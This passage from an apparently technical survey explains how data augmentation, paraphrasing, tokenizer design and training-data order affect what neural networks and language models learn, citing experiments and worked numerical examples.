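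In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) traced much of these networks' preference for texture over shape to augmentation. The smallest standard random crops keep only 8% of an image, so they might show an elephant's skin but not its outline. Texture therefore predicts the label in nearly every crop, while the overall shape is often missing. When the researchers replaced random crops with central ones, shape bias rose by 4.6 to 9.3 percentage points across the four architectures they tested. For ResNet-50, it rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

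They then added other changes to ResNet-50's training one by one. Each row of the table includes all the changes above it.

| Training | Shape bias | Matched shape | Matched texture | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Color distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
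| Crops keep at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Each alteration applied to 75% of images, up from 50% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Three times as many epochs | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

In the last two rows, the network chose shape more often than texture. The score of 62.2% excludes the many images for which its answer matched neither, and the network named the right shape for only 38.3% of all images. But its accuracy on sketches, which contain little texture, rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, so the change was not limited to cue-conflict images.

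A network that classifies images by texture may still represent shape. Hermann and colleagues recovered more information about shape from the later layers of trained networks than the networks' answers reflected.

### Do current vision models prefer texture?

Newer studies cast doubt on the test used in these experiments. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that ordinary networks scored much higher on shape bias when the conflicting texture covered only the object and not the background. The gain was as large as the one from training on stylized images, a method designed to teach shape. Part of the "texture bias" may therefore come from how much of each picture the texture fills.

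In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues used a different test. They removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. They reduced texture by smoothing the image while keeping its edges, and disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid mainly breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept on 800 images.

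| Observer | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that older convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape. However, their 6 × 6 shuffle was a stronger alteration than their smoothing. By their measurements, the shuffle left less than a fifth of the edge structure, while smoothing left about half of the fine texture. A larger drop in the last column therefore doesn't prove that local shape matters more than texture.

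Comparing networks within a column is safer. The two ResNet-50 models have the same architecture, but the one trained with the modern recipe kept more than twice as much accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle. That recipe has stronger augmentation, but also more regularization and longer training, so we can't tell how much augmentation contributed. Some augmentations also resemble the test, so a network trained on images with missing squares may simply be better prepared for broken-up pictures.

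Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to measuring shape bias as a ratio, because a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. They built a new set of images that isolate shape or texture, and scored each cue separately by how high the network ranks the right label. The right label earns 1 point if it is ranked first, 1/2 if second, and 1/100 if hundredth.

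Researchers tested 32 ResNet-50 models trained with different methods. The baseline model, trained with random crops only, had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test and 0.49, almost exactly even, on the new one. Augmentations that mix two images or mask part of one made networks more sensitive to both shape and texture. A single ratio between the two doesn't show this, because it can stay the same when both increase.

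The new test also showed a preference for shape in every model it covered from OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two large families of vision models. The old test showed no clear preference in two of the three OpenCLIP models. But Kim and colleagues judged their test partly by whether it gave the expected results for training methods meant to encourage a preference for shape, so it would be circular to treat those results as independent evidence that the methods work.

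Together, the newer studies cast doubt on whether convolutional networks have a general texture bias and find that several current models rely heavily on shape. They don't overturn the finding that augmentation changes which cues a network uses. Wolff and colleagues' blurring experiments, discussed in the previous section, show that the shape-bias score also depends on preprocessing at test time.

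### Higher average accuracy, lower accuracy for some categories

An augmentation can raise a network's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on particular classes. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with increasingly aggressive random crops, averaging results over 20 runs for each setting. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

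The effect carried over to iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 10,000 kinds of living things. When the trained networks were frozen and a linear classifier was fitted to their representations of these photographs, using random crops in the original ImageNet training lowered accuracy on one iNaturalist category from 70% to 30%. Someone who chose the network with the best ImageNet score would not have known about this drop.

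Balestriero and colleagues attribute the losses to crops that remove whatever justified the label. A small crop of an academic gown might contain only the graduate's cap, but the network is still trained to output "academic gown". How often this happens depends on the category, so one crop setting can't suit all of them. The effect of cropping also depends on the architecture. A test at 95% confidence indicated that random crops had failed to raise accuracy for 4.5% of categories in ResNet-50, 1.0% in a vision transformer and 0.1% in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network newer than ResNet-50.

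Part of the damage came from the labels. ImageNet gives each picture one label, but some pictures show several objects and some categories, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are nearly the same. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis with labels that allow more than one right answer. For the 50 categories that strong cropping hurt most, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 5 percentage points to 1. Accuracy on barn spider was now highest with the most aggressive crops.

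Some real mistakes remained. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions in the worst-affected categories into four groups:

- 53% were between similar but distinct things, such as a frying pan and a wok.
- 21% were between things that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a graduate's cap.
- 16% were between categories that mean nearly the same thing.
- 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

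They also explain why it didn't help when Balestriero and colleagues turned off random crops for the categories that lost accuracy. Suppose "wheel" is one of these categories. Small crops of car pictures often show just a wheel, and the network learns to label them "car". If we stop cropping only the wheel pictures, the network still sees these car crops and learns to call a wheel a car, so we need to change how the car pictures are cropped.

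Kirichenko and colleagues weakened the crops for the 50 categories whose labels the network had begun to assign wrongly to other images more often. Average accuracy on the categories harmed by cropping rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Turning off crops for the harmed categories themselves had lowered their accuracy to 43.0%.

### Paraphrased text and stored facts

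Developers can augment text by paraphrasing it or reordering its sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested how this affects the way a model stores facts. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and place of work. They wrote a six-sentence biography of each and trained small language models from scratch on the biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other half.

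A 124-million-parameter model trained on one biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order, could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A larger model that saw each biography 1,350 times also failed, as did many ways of fine-tuning. With five biographies per person, each worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

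| Biographies in pretraining | Accuracy on questions about new people |
| --- | --- |
| One, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, fixed order | 41% |
| Five with the same wording, shuffled | 70% |
| Five with different wording, shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes that tried to read each fact from the model's activations at different points in a biography. When the model was trained on one biography per person, with the facts in a fixed order, the probes could read the employer only about 1% of the time just after the person's name, no better than guessing, but 99.5% of the time just before the employer appeared in the text. The model had linked the employer to the person's birth date, birth city and university. Those facts together identify nearly everyone in the dataset, so this method predicts the next word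 very well, but it fails on a question that gives only a name.

Shuffling makes that method unreliable, because any of the other facts may now come later in the text and only the name always comes first. After training on five reworded and shuffled biographies, the probe could identify the employer right after the name 99.9% of the time. Across the different training sets, a probe's accuracy from the name alone closely matched the model's accuracy at answering questions. So augmentation changed where the model stored a fact, and this determined whether fine-tuning could make the fact available.

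A single shuffle doesn't help because each person still has only one text, which the model can memorize as a sequence. It does some harm because the birth date no longer always comes right after the name. In the fixed-order version, the model got 33% of birth dates right but did poorly on the other facts.

Augmenting some people's biographies also improved the model's accuracy on other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one shuffled biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect. The model seems to have learned to attach facts to names in general, but only from texts of a similar kind.

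### Does rewriting help large models?

Real training data is messier than invented biographies and often already repeats important facts in many forms. Later studies disagreed about whether paraphrasing helps. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that paraphrasing helped only with smaller batches in their experiments, which may explain the disagreement. If so, whether paraphrasing has any effect depends on another pipeline choice, the batch size.

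They continued pretraining OLMo-2 models on 36 recent scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports. Besides paraphrases, they tried "auxiliary views", which explain the same material as a textbook chapter, a blog post or a set of questions and answers. Each condition had the same number of tokens about the documents. The table shows multiple-choice results for the 7-billion-parameter model in a setup designed to resemble its original pretraining.

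| Training text | Stated facts | Inferences from the facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original documents | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference here. Auxiliary views helped with both kinds of question, even though they contained the exact words of the answers less often than the original documents did. However, the model trained only on auxiliary views was worse at completing sentences with the documents' exact wording. Larger models benefited more, and a 1-billion-parameter model gained little.

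Developers now rewrite training text on a large scale. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens that a language model produced by rephrasing web pages. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a new language model's developers first added rewritten versions of only the factual sources they considered most useful, such as online encyclopedias. Longer pretraining runs on a much larger mix of data did not bring the expected gains on factual questions, and sometimes scored below shorter runs. The developers then extended the rewriting to a broader collection of factual web pages. They attribute most of the final model's improvement on factual questions to this rewriting and to keeping more of the relevant documents during collection and filtering.

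## Tokenization

A language model receives text as a list of token numbers, not as letters. It uses each number to look up an embedding, a vector that is its first representation of that token. Developers often borrow a tokenizer from an older model. Meta reused GPT-2's tokenizer for its OPT models, for example, and the Pythia models use one made for GPT-NeoX. *Beyond Text Compression* (Lotz, Lopes and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers rarely document their reasons for such choices.

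### Normalization and pre-splitting

Some tokenizers begin by normalizing the text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, often has more than one way to write the same text. For example, é can be a single character or an e followed by a separate accent. The two look identical on screen, but a tokenizer that doesn't normalize may turn them into different tokens. The normalization form NFC prevents this by always joining the parts, and NFD by always separating them. A stronger form, NFKC, also replaces styled characters with plain ones, so that ² becomes 2. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 popular tokenizers, ten of which do no Unicode normalization.

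Next, most tokenizers split the text into chunks, usually at spaces and wherever letters, digits and punctuation meet. No token can cross one of these splits, so "New York" can't become a single token. The rules differ in small ways. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", while the one for BLOOM, a multilingual model, leaves it whole. GPT-4's tokenizer splits numbers into groups of at most three digits, so 1337 becomes 133 and 7.

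### Building a vocabulary by hand

The tokenizer then divides each chunk into tokens from its vocabulary. Most developers build that vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, a data compression method that Philip Gage published in 1994. It starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose.

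Suppose the sample contains "cat" six times, "cats" three times, "hat" four times and "car" twice. Each word keeps the space before it, written here as a dot, so the starting characters are ·, a, c, h, r, s and t. The first three merges are:

1. a + t, which occurs 13 times, becomes "at".
2. · + c, which occurs 11 times, becomes "·c".
3. ·c + at, which occurs 9 times, becomes "·cat".

If we stop here, the vocabulary has ten tokens. To tokenize new text, the program splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them.

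| Text | Tokens |
| --- | --- |
| "cat" after a space | ·cat |
| "cats" after a space | ·cat, s |
| "cat" at the start of a line | c, at |
| "cta", a typo, after a space | ·c, t, a |

Removing the leading space or swapping two letters replaces the token "·cat" with two or three others. A person sees almost the same word, but the model looks up entirely different vectors. This vocabulary has no capital C. Some tokenizers replace a missing character with an "unknown" marker, while most newer ones include all 256 possible bytes, so they can encode any text.

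The rule for choosing merges matters too. WordPiece, a related method, scores each pair by dividing its count by the product of its two parts' counts. In our sample, "a" occurs 15 times, and "t" and "at" each occur 13 times, so "at" scores 13/(15 × 13) ≈ 0.067. The pair "ts" occurs only three times, but "s" occurs nowhere else, so "ts" scores 3/(13 × 3) ≈ 0.077. WordPiece would merge "ts" first.

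### When a word arrives in pieces

Training adjusts the vector for "·cat" every time that token appears. If the word is split into "·c", "t" and "a", the model gets three vectors that it also uses in many unrelated words, and its attention layers have to combine them. A model that can use only the current and earlier tokens at each position can't combine all three before the position of the last one. Splitting can also help, because a model that receives "dogs" as "dog" and "s" can reuse what it has learned about "dog".

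When text is split into small pieces, a network seems to use some of its layers to join them. Altıntaş and colleagues cite Dang, Raviv and Galke's 2025 comparison of mT5 and ByT5, which have the same architecture and training data. mT5 processes text as ordinary word pieces, while ByT5 processes it as single bytes. ByT5 needed more layers before its activations encoded the structure of words.

A word's tokens also affect how likely the model is to produce it. We can't measure this effect by comparing words that have their own token with words that don't, because words with their own token are more common. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using the order in which byte-pair encoding adds tokens. If the vocabulary stops at 32,000 merges, the strings just before and just after the cutoff are about equally common, but only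 those before it get their own tokens. A sudden jump in the model's predictions at the cutoff must then come from the tokenizer.

In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings that just made it into the vocabulary and −10.60 for strings that just missed it. That difference of 2.88 means having its own token made a string about 17 times as likely. At 850 million parameters, the log difference was around 1, or a factor of 2.7. A perfect model would show no difference, because the text is the same either way. But the effect grew slowly through most of training as the small model improved, and it did not shrink with training in the largest model tested. Lesci and colleagues trained mostly small models on English, so the size of the effect in today's largest models is unknown.

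### Digits and arithmetic

*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) showed that the way a tokenizer groups digits can cause arithmetic errors. The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which split long numbers into groups of three digits from the left. Adding commas to the numbers made the groups start from the right.

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the left | 830 208 0 | 352 945 6 | 118 315 36 |
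| From the right, with commas | 8 302 080 | 3 529 456 | 11 831 536 |

In the first row, 830 and 352 are in units of ten thousand, but 118 is in units of a hundred thousand, so the model can't work out the sum group by group. In the second row, the groups line up by place value. Adding commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

Commas might also help because they are a familiar way to write numbers, or because they give the model more tokens to compute with. Singh and Strouse tested both explanations on GPT-3.5. Unusual separators such as # worked about as well as commas when they grouped digits from the right. Extra spaces did not help, and neither did separators that grouped digits from the left.

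When the sum had more digits than either number being added, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of ordinary problems right. In almost all of its wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, which begins the answer's second token, was wrong. Asking the model to repeat the problem with commas before solving it removed most of the errors.

These results come from models released in 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. They also show only how finished models respond to different digit groupings, not what the models would have learned with another tokenizer. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that, in a training experiment with small models, single-digit tokens gave better results than three-digit ones but used the most tokens per number. Developers still disagree about which to use. According to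 *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use single digits, while OpenAI's latest open models use tokens of up to three digits, as Llama 3 does.

How numbers are split into tokens changes the computation a model has to learn. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives the example of 347 + 231. A model with three-digit tokens has to produce 578 in one pass through its layers, while a model with single-digit tokens only has to produce the 5 in its first pass and can produce the other digits in later ones.

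Tokenization also changes how a network represents numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes models trained to add six-digit numbers. When the tokenizer split each number into two three-digit tokens, a probe could use a token's embedding to find its remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. When most numbers had a single token of their own, the embeddings contained no such pattern.

### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

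Models such as Llama and Qwen differ in far more than their tokenizers, so comparing them can't isolate the tokenizer's effect. For TokSuite, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers. Each had about one billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and was trained on about 100 billion tokens, with 40 billion in English and the rest split equally among Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

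All the models started from the same weights. For the embeddings, the researchers combined the 14 vocabularies into one list and gave each token a random starting vector, so if two tokenizers both had a token for "dog", their models began with the same vector for it.

The researchers then wrote easy multiple-choice questions, such as one about the capital of France, and had native speakers alter them in realistic ways. The alterations included typos, missing spaces, Turkish typed on an English keyboard, and Latin letters replaced with identical-looking Cyrillic ones. The benchmark has about 5,000 items, including some on mathematics and science. It measures the relative drop in accuracy:

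drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions

A model that falls from 90% to 72% has a relative drop of 0.20. The table shows the average drop over 11 groups of alterations and, separately, the drop for Unicode styling, such as circled or superscript letters.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | Training text (GB) | Average drop | Drop with Unicode styling |
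| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 216 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 477 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| BLOOM | 250,680 | 438 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| ByT5 | 259 | 100 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Comma | 64,000 | 279 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| mBERT | 110,000 | 446 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 467 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 264 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Phi-3 | 32,064 | 287 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2 | 256,128 | 471 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
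| Qwen-3 | 151,646 | 411 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2 | 128,256 | 452 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Aya | 255,029 | 468 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 437 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

Styled text caused the largest drop, at 0.53 on average. XGLM's drop was only 0.11 because its tokenizer applies NFKC, which turns most styled letters into plain ones before the model receives them. But this also means the model can't write styled text or tell it from plain text. On the other ten groups of alterations, XGLM's average drop was 0.23, slightly worse than the overall average of 0.21.

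TokenMonster had the smallest average drop, although its vocabulary is small and built only from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it benefits from giving a word the same tokens with or without a leading space. However, the TokenMonster model answered only 88% of the original English questions correctly, compared with 98% for the Gemma-2 version. This may make its drop look slightly smaller, since the questions a weaker model gets right are probably the easier ones.

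Noise such as typos and missing spaces did more damage outside English, with an average drop of 0.21 compared with 0.15 in English. If the space is missing from the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (number of days), the Llama tokenizer splits the text into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", none of which matches either word. ByT5 loses only one byte from an otherwise unchanged sequence, and it was among the best on non-English noise.

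### How far the TokSuite results go

Most of the average scores are close together, so chance could explain some of the differences. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained the Llama version from two other seeds and got drops of 0.24 and 0.27, compared with 0.26 originally. Thirteen of the 14 tokenizers fall between 0.22 and 0.27, a range not much wider than that of the three Llama runs. The researchers tested many of the differences for significance, but they did so by resampling the questions, not the training runs. A change of seed is unlikely to explain TokenMonster's 0.17 or XGLM's result on styled text, because both are far from the other tokenizers' results.

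The models also trained on different amounts of text. A token covers one byte in ByT5 but several in most other tokenizers, so 100 billion tokens came to 100 GB for ByT5 and 477 GB for XGLM. Giving every model the same text would have required different numbers of training steps, which the researchers considered a worse problem.

In a check using four models trained on identical text, the drops were 0.23 for Llama, 0.24 for Gemma-2 and Comma, and 0.25 for Qwen-3. Comma had the smallest drop of the four in the main experiment but lost that advantage here, even though it trained on 70% more tokens than before. Extra text therefore doesn't seem to make a model more robust, but the four tokenizers also barely differed in this check. It didn't include TokenMonster or ByT5, which had trained on the least text in the main experiment.

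TokSuite also does not show which feature of a tokenizer matters, because its 14 tokenizers differ simultaneously in vocabulary size, merging method, normalization, pre-splitting and the text used to build them. Altıntaş and colleagues acknowledge this. XGLM's normalization is the clearest exception, because the alterations XGLM is robust to are the ones NFKC removes.

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design affects robustness more than model size, training time or data does. They trained Llama-style models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the average drops were 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. The largest model improved mostly on noisy text. Their tests of commercial models fit the conclusion less well. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had a drop of 0.11, while the TokSuite model with the same tokenizer had a drop of 0.26. That gap is larger than the range among the 14 tokenizers.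 Qwen3-8B is bigger and was trained on different data, and far more of it, so we can't tell which difference helped, but a model can clearly become much more robust without a new tokenizer.

### Which languages are affected

Tokenizer choice may hardly matter for ordinary English tasks. Lotz and colleagues used six tokenizers to train models of about 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters, mostly on English. At the larger size, average scores on reasoning tests ranged only from 54.7% to 56.3%, and the ranking of tokenizers at one size didn't reliably predict the ranking at the other. The same was true of summarizing English news.

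On translation, the choice of tokenizer made a consistent difference. After fine-tuning, the small model with Aya's multilingual tokenizer had a lower error score (8.7) than the large model with GPT-2's (9.6). The small model's advantage may come partly from its vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, whose embeddings brought the model to 566 million parameters.

*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, October 2026) is the largest controlled study so far. The researchers trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers on a mixture that included 31 languages. In the main comparison, each model had 1.27 billion parameters and trained on 9.2 billion tokens. The main measure was bits per byte (lower is better), which is the model's total loss on a text, in bits, divided by the text's length in bytes.

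In all 31 languages, scores varied more between tokenizers than between random seeds. No tokenizer was best in every language, and 16 of the 54 came first in at least one. Languages with less training data tended to be more sensitive to the choice of tokenizer (rank correlation −0.52).

Leaving a language out of the text used to build the tokenizer worsened that language's score in every case. Giving rare languages a larger share of that text also made results worse. Meister and colleagues built one tokenizer in which the languages with the least model-training data got the largest shares. Tamil got the largest share, and its score worsened by 0.267 bits per byte, more than any other language's. Giving 30 languages equal shares also worsened scores for the less common ones in all five comparisons.

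Meister and colleagues suspect that the model had too little Tamil text to learn good embeddings for the extra tokens. The result also depends on repetition of the training data, which their models normally trained on two or three times. When no document was repeated, Tamil's score worsened by only 0.14, and there was no longer any sign that rarer languages suffered more.

Seven of 25 single changes to a tokenizer's design changed the average score by no more than the variation between runs. The models stayed close to chance on two reasoning benchmarks, so the study is mainly about text prediction, not performance on tasks.

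### Whether bits per byte is a fair measure

Researchers use bits per byte because loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. In November 2026, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, argued that it still favors some tokenizers over others:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (bits / token)

An untrained model treats all V tokens in its vocabulary as equally likely, so encoding each token takes log₂V bits. Our 15-word sample has 63 characters, counting spaces. With only the seven starting characters as tokens, the score is log₂7 ≈ 2.81 bits per byte. With the three merged tokens added, the sample is 30 tokens long and the score falls to 30 × log₂10 / 63 ≈ 1.58, even though the model has still learned nothing. On English web text, Schaeffer and Koyejo found that untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens.

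This head start might not matter if lower bits per byte still meant a more capable trained model. To find out, they compared existing models with 85 different tokenizers. If bits per byte tracked ability, it would have a strong negative correlation with test scores. The correlations were +0.02 for a grammar test, −0.22 and −0.28 for two programming tests, and −0.30 for math problems. Test scores varied between tokenizers only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as they varied by chance between runs. This noise would weaken any correlation, but the least noisy test had the weakest one.

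Schaeffer and Koyejo explain the mismatch by splitting a model's loss on the correct multiple-choice answer into parts. One part measures how unlikely the model is to give any of the listed options rather than some other text. Another measures how unlikely it is to pick the correct option from those listed, and only this part affects accuracy. They calculated both for 49 models, including those from TokSuite. In all 16 combinations of benchmark, scoring method and model set, changing the tokenizer mainly changed the first part.

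The criticism limits what we can conclude from the study of 54 tokenizers. The study shows that tokenizers change how efficiently a model encodes each language, but a better score doesn't necessarily mean the model is more capable in that language. A multilingual grammar test gives some independent support, since scores varied more between tokenizers than between seeds in 21 of its 24 languages. TokSuite's main results don't have this problem because they use accuracy. But Altıntaş and colleagues also took similar bits per byte as a sign that their 14 models were equally well trained. That argument is weaker if bits per byte isn't a neutral measure.

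### Tokens the model has hardly seen

Developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, often using text that differs from the training data. A string can be common enough in the tokenizer's text to get its own token but hardly appear in the training data. Suppose the tokenizer's text includes a web forum where one user name appears thousands of times, and the developers later leave that forum out of the training data. The name keeps its token, but the training data has too few examples for the model to learn how to use it.

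Training changes a token's input vector only when the token appears in a batch, because otherwise the vector doesn't affect the loss. The exception is weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at every step. With TokSuite's settings (a peak learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps), the vector of a token that never appeared would shrink to less than 1% of its starting length, assuming the decay applies to embeddings. Without weight decay, it would keep its random starting value. In both cases, if the token appears after training, the later layers receive an input they were never trained on.

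According to Singh and Strouse, Rumbelow and a co-author known as mwatkins found many such tokens in 2023, which led models to produce unpredictable and often comical text. Researchers now call them under-trained tokens, and Land and Bartolo published a study of them in 2024. Citing that study, Lotz and colleagues warn that borrowing a tokenizer can, in severe cases, cause poor performance and unintended behavior. A standard benchmark is unlikely to reveal the problem because its questions would have to contain one of those rare strings.

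## The order of training data

Most developers shuffle their training examples, and training recipes seldom include any other detail about order. But training still has some order built in, because pretraining, midtraining and post-training follow one another, and some researchers also sort the examples, for instance from easy to hard. The effects of order range from barely detectable to very large, depending mostly on how far the order departs from a random shuffle.

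### Swapping two training steps

Each training step changes the weights, and the next batch's gradient depends on their new values. The curvature of the loss is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights change. It is the second derivative of the loss when there is a single weight, and a matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, when there are many.

Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two batches at the starting weights θ, and H₁ and H₂ their curvatures. If batch 1 comes first, the weights move to θ − ηg₁. At that point, the gradient for batch 2 is no longer g₂ but approximately g₂ − ηH₂g₁. After both steps, the weights are

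θ₁₂ ≈ θ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

In the opposite order, they are

θ₂₁ ≈ θ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₁g₂

Most of this is the same in both orders and cancels when we subtract:

θ₁₂ − θ₂₁ ≈ η²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂)

For example, suppose a single weight starts at θ = 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and two batches have losses ½(θ − 1)² and 2(θ + 1)². The gradients are θ − 1 and 4(θ + 1), so g₁ = −1 and g₂ = 4 at the start. The curvatures are H₁ = 1 and H₂ = 4.

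- With batch 1 first, the weight moves to 0.1. Batch 2's gradient there is 4.4, so the weight ends at 0.1 − 0.44 = −0.34.
- With batch 2 first, the weight moves to −0.4. Batch 1's gradient there is −1.4, so the weight ends at −0.4 + 0.14 = −0.26.

The difference is −0.08, which matches the formula: 0.01 × (4 × (−1) − 1 × 4) = −0.08. The match is exact because both losses have constant curvature. In real networks the match is approximate, but *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) found that the measured difference was 99% to 100% of the predicted difference for learning rates up to 0.01.

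If both losses had a constant slope, H₁ and H₂ would be zero and the order of the data would make no difference. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) compares the effect of order to walking on a globe, where going east and then north takes you to a different place than going north and then east.

In this example, the later batch has more influence. Batch 2's loss is lowest at θ = −1, and the weight ends closer to −1 when batch 2 comes last. If we kept repeating the two steps in the same order, the weight would settle at about −0.74 with batch 2 last and −0.57 with batch 1 last. With smaller steps, both values would move toward −0.6, where the combined loss is lowest.

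### What shuffling leaves behind

If a coin toss decides which batch comes first, each run ends with the weight at either −0.34 or −0.26, and the average over many runs is −0.30. A developer usually keeps the model from a single run, so its weight will be one of those two values.

Shuffling makes the effects of order partly cancel over a long run. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) explains that these effects add up if they all point the same way, but behave like a random walk if their directions are random. With 10,000 effects of equal size, the total would be 10,000 times a single effect in the first case and about 100 times in the second. The remaining effect may still matter, since Kwok and colleagues' butterfly-effect experiments showed that changing one weight at the start of training can lead to a different solution.

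The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers use optimizers such as AdamW, which keep running averages of past gradients. Sweeney (2026) shows in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* that with such an optimizer, the effect of order over a short stretch of training is generally proportional to η instead of η². Halving a small learning rate therefore halves the effect, whereas with plain gradient descent it would reduce the effect to a quarter.

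The order of training data can affect what a network learns because the optimizer spreads each gradient's effect over many steps. With a common setting, it applies 10% of the effect immediately and a tenth of the remainder at each later step. After 16 steps, it has applied about 81% of the first gradient but only 10% of the last. Later steps apply the rest, so fresh shuffling can average out much of this imbalance over a longer run.

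Sweeney tested whether the remaining noise could mislead a developer. He fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on two mixtures of math and code, one split 50/50 and the other 70/30, with 25 shuffles of each. The last column of the table uses his formula for the number of shuffles needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Learning rate | Gap between mixtures, relative to spread across shuffles | How often a single shuffle of each gives the wrong winner | Shuffles needed per mixture |
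| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00005 | 1.43 | 16.5% | About 8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.49 | 33.0% | About 65 |
| 0.0002 | 0.30 | 43.7% | About 170 |

The mixtures differed by less than 0.002 in loss, and a large difference would show up with any shuffle. But developers often choose between nearly equal options, and using the same shuffle for both doesn't show how much the result depends on that shuffle.

### How much ordinary reshuffling changes

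Reshuffling the training data seems to change the final loss about as much as changing the initial weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five 300-million-parameter models under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0072 when only the shuffle changed, 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, and 0.0082 when both changed. Independent sources of variation would have given about 0.0105 when both changed. The observed 0.0082 fits the butterfly effect, in which any small disturbance produces most of the possible variation, but five runs per condition are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely.

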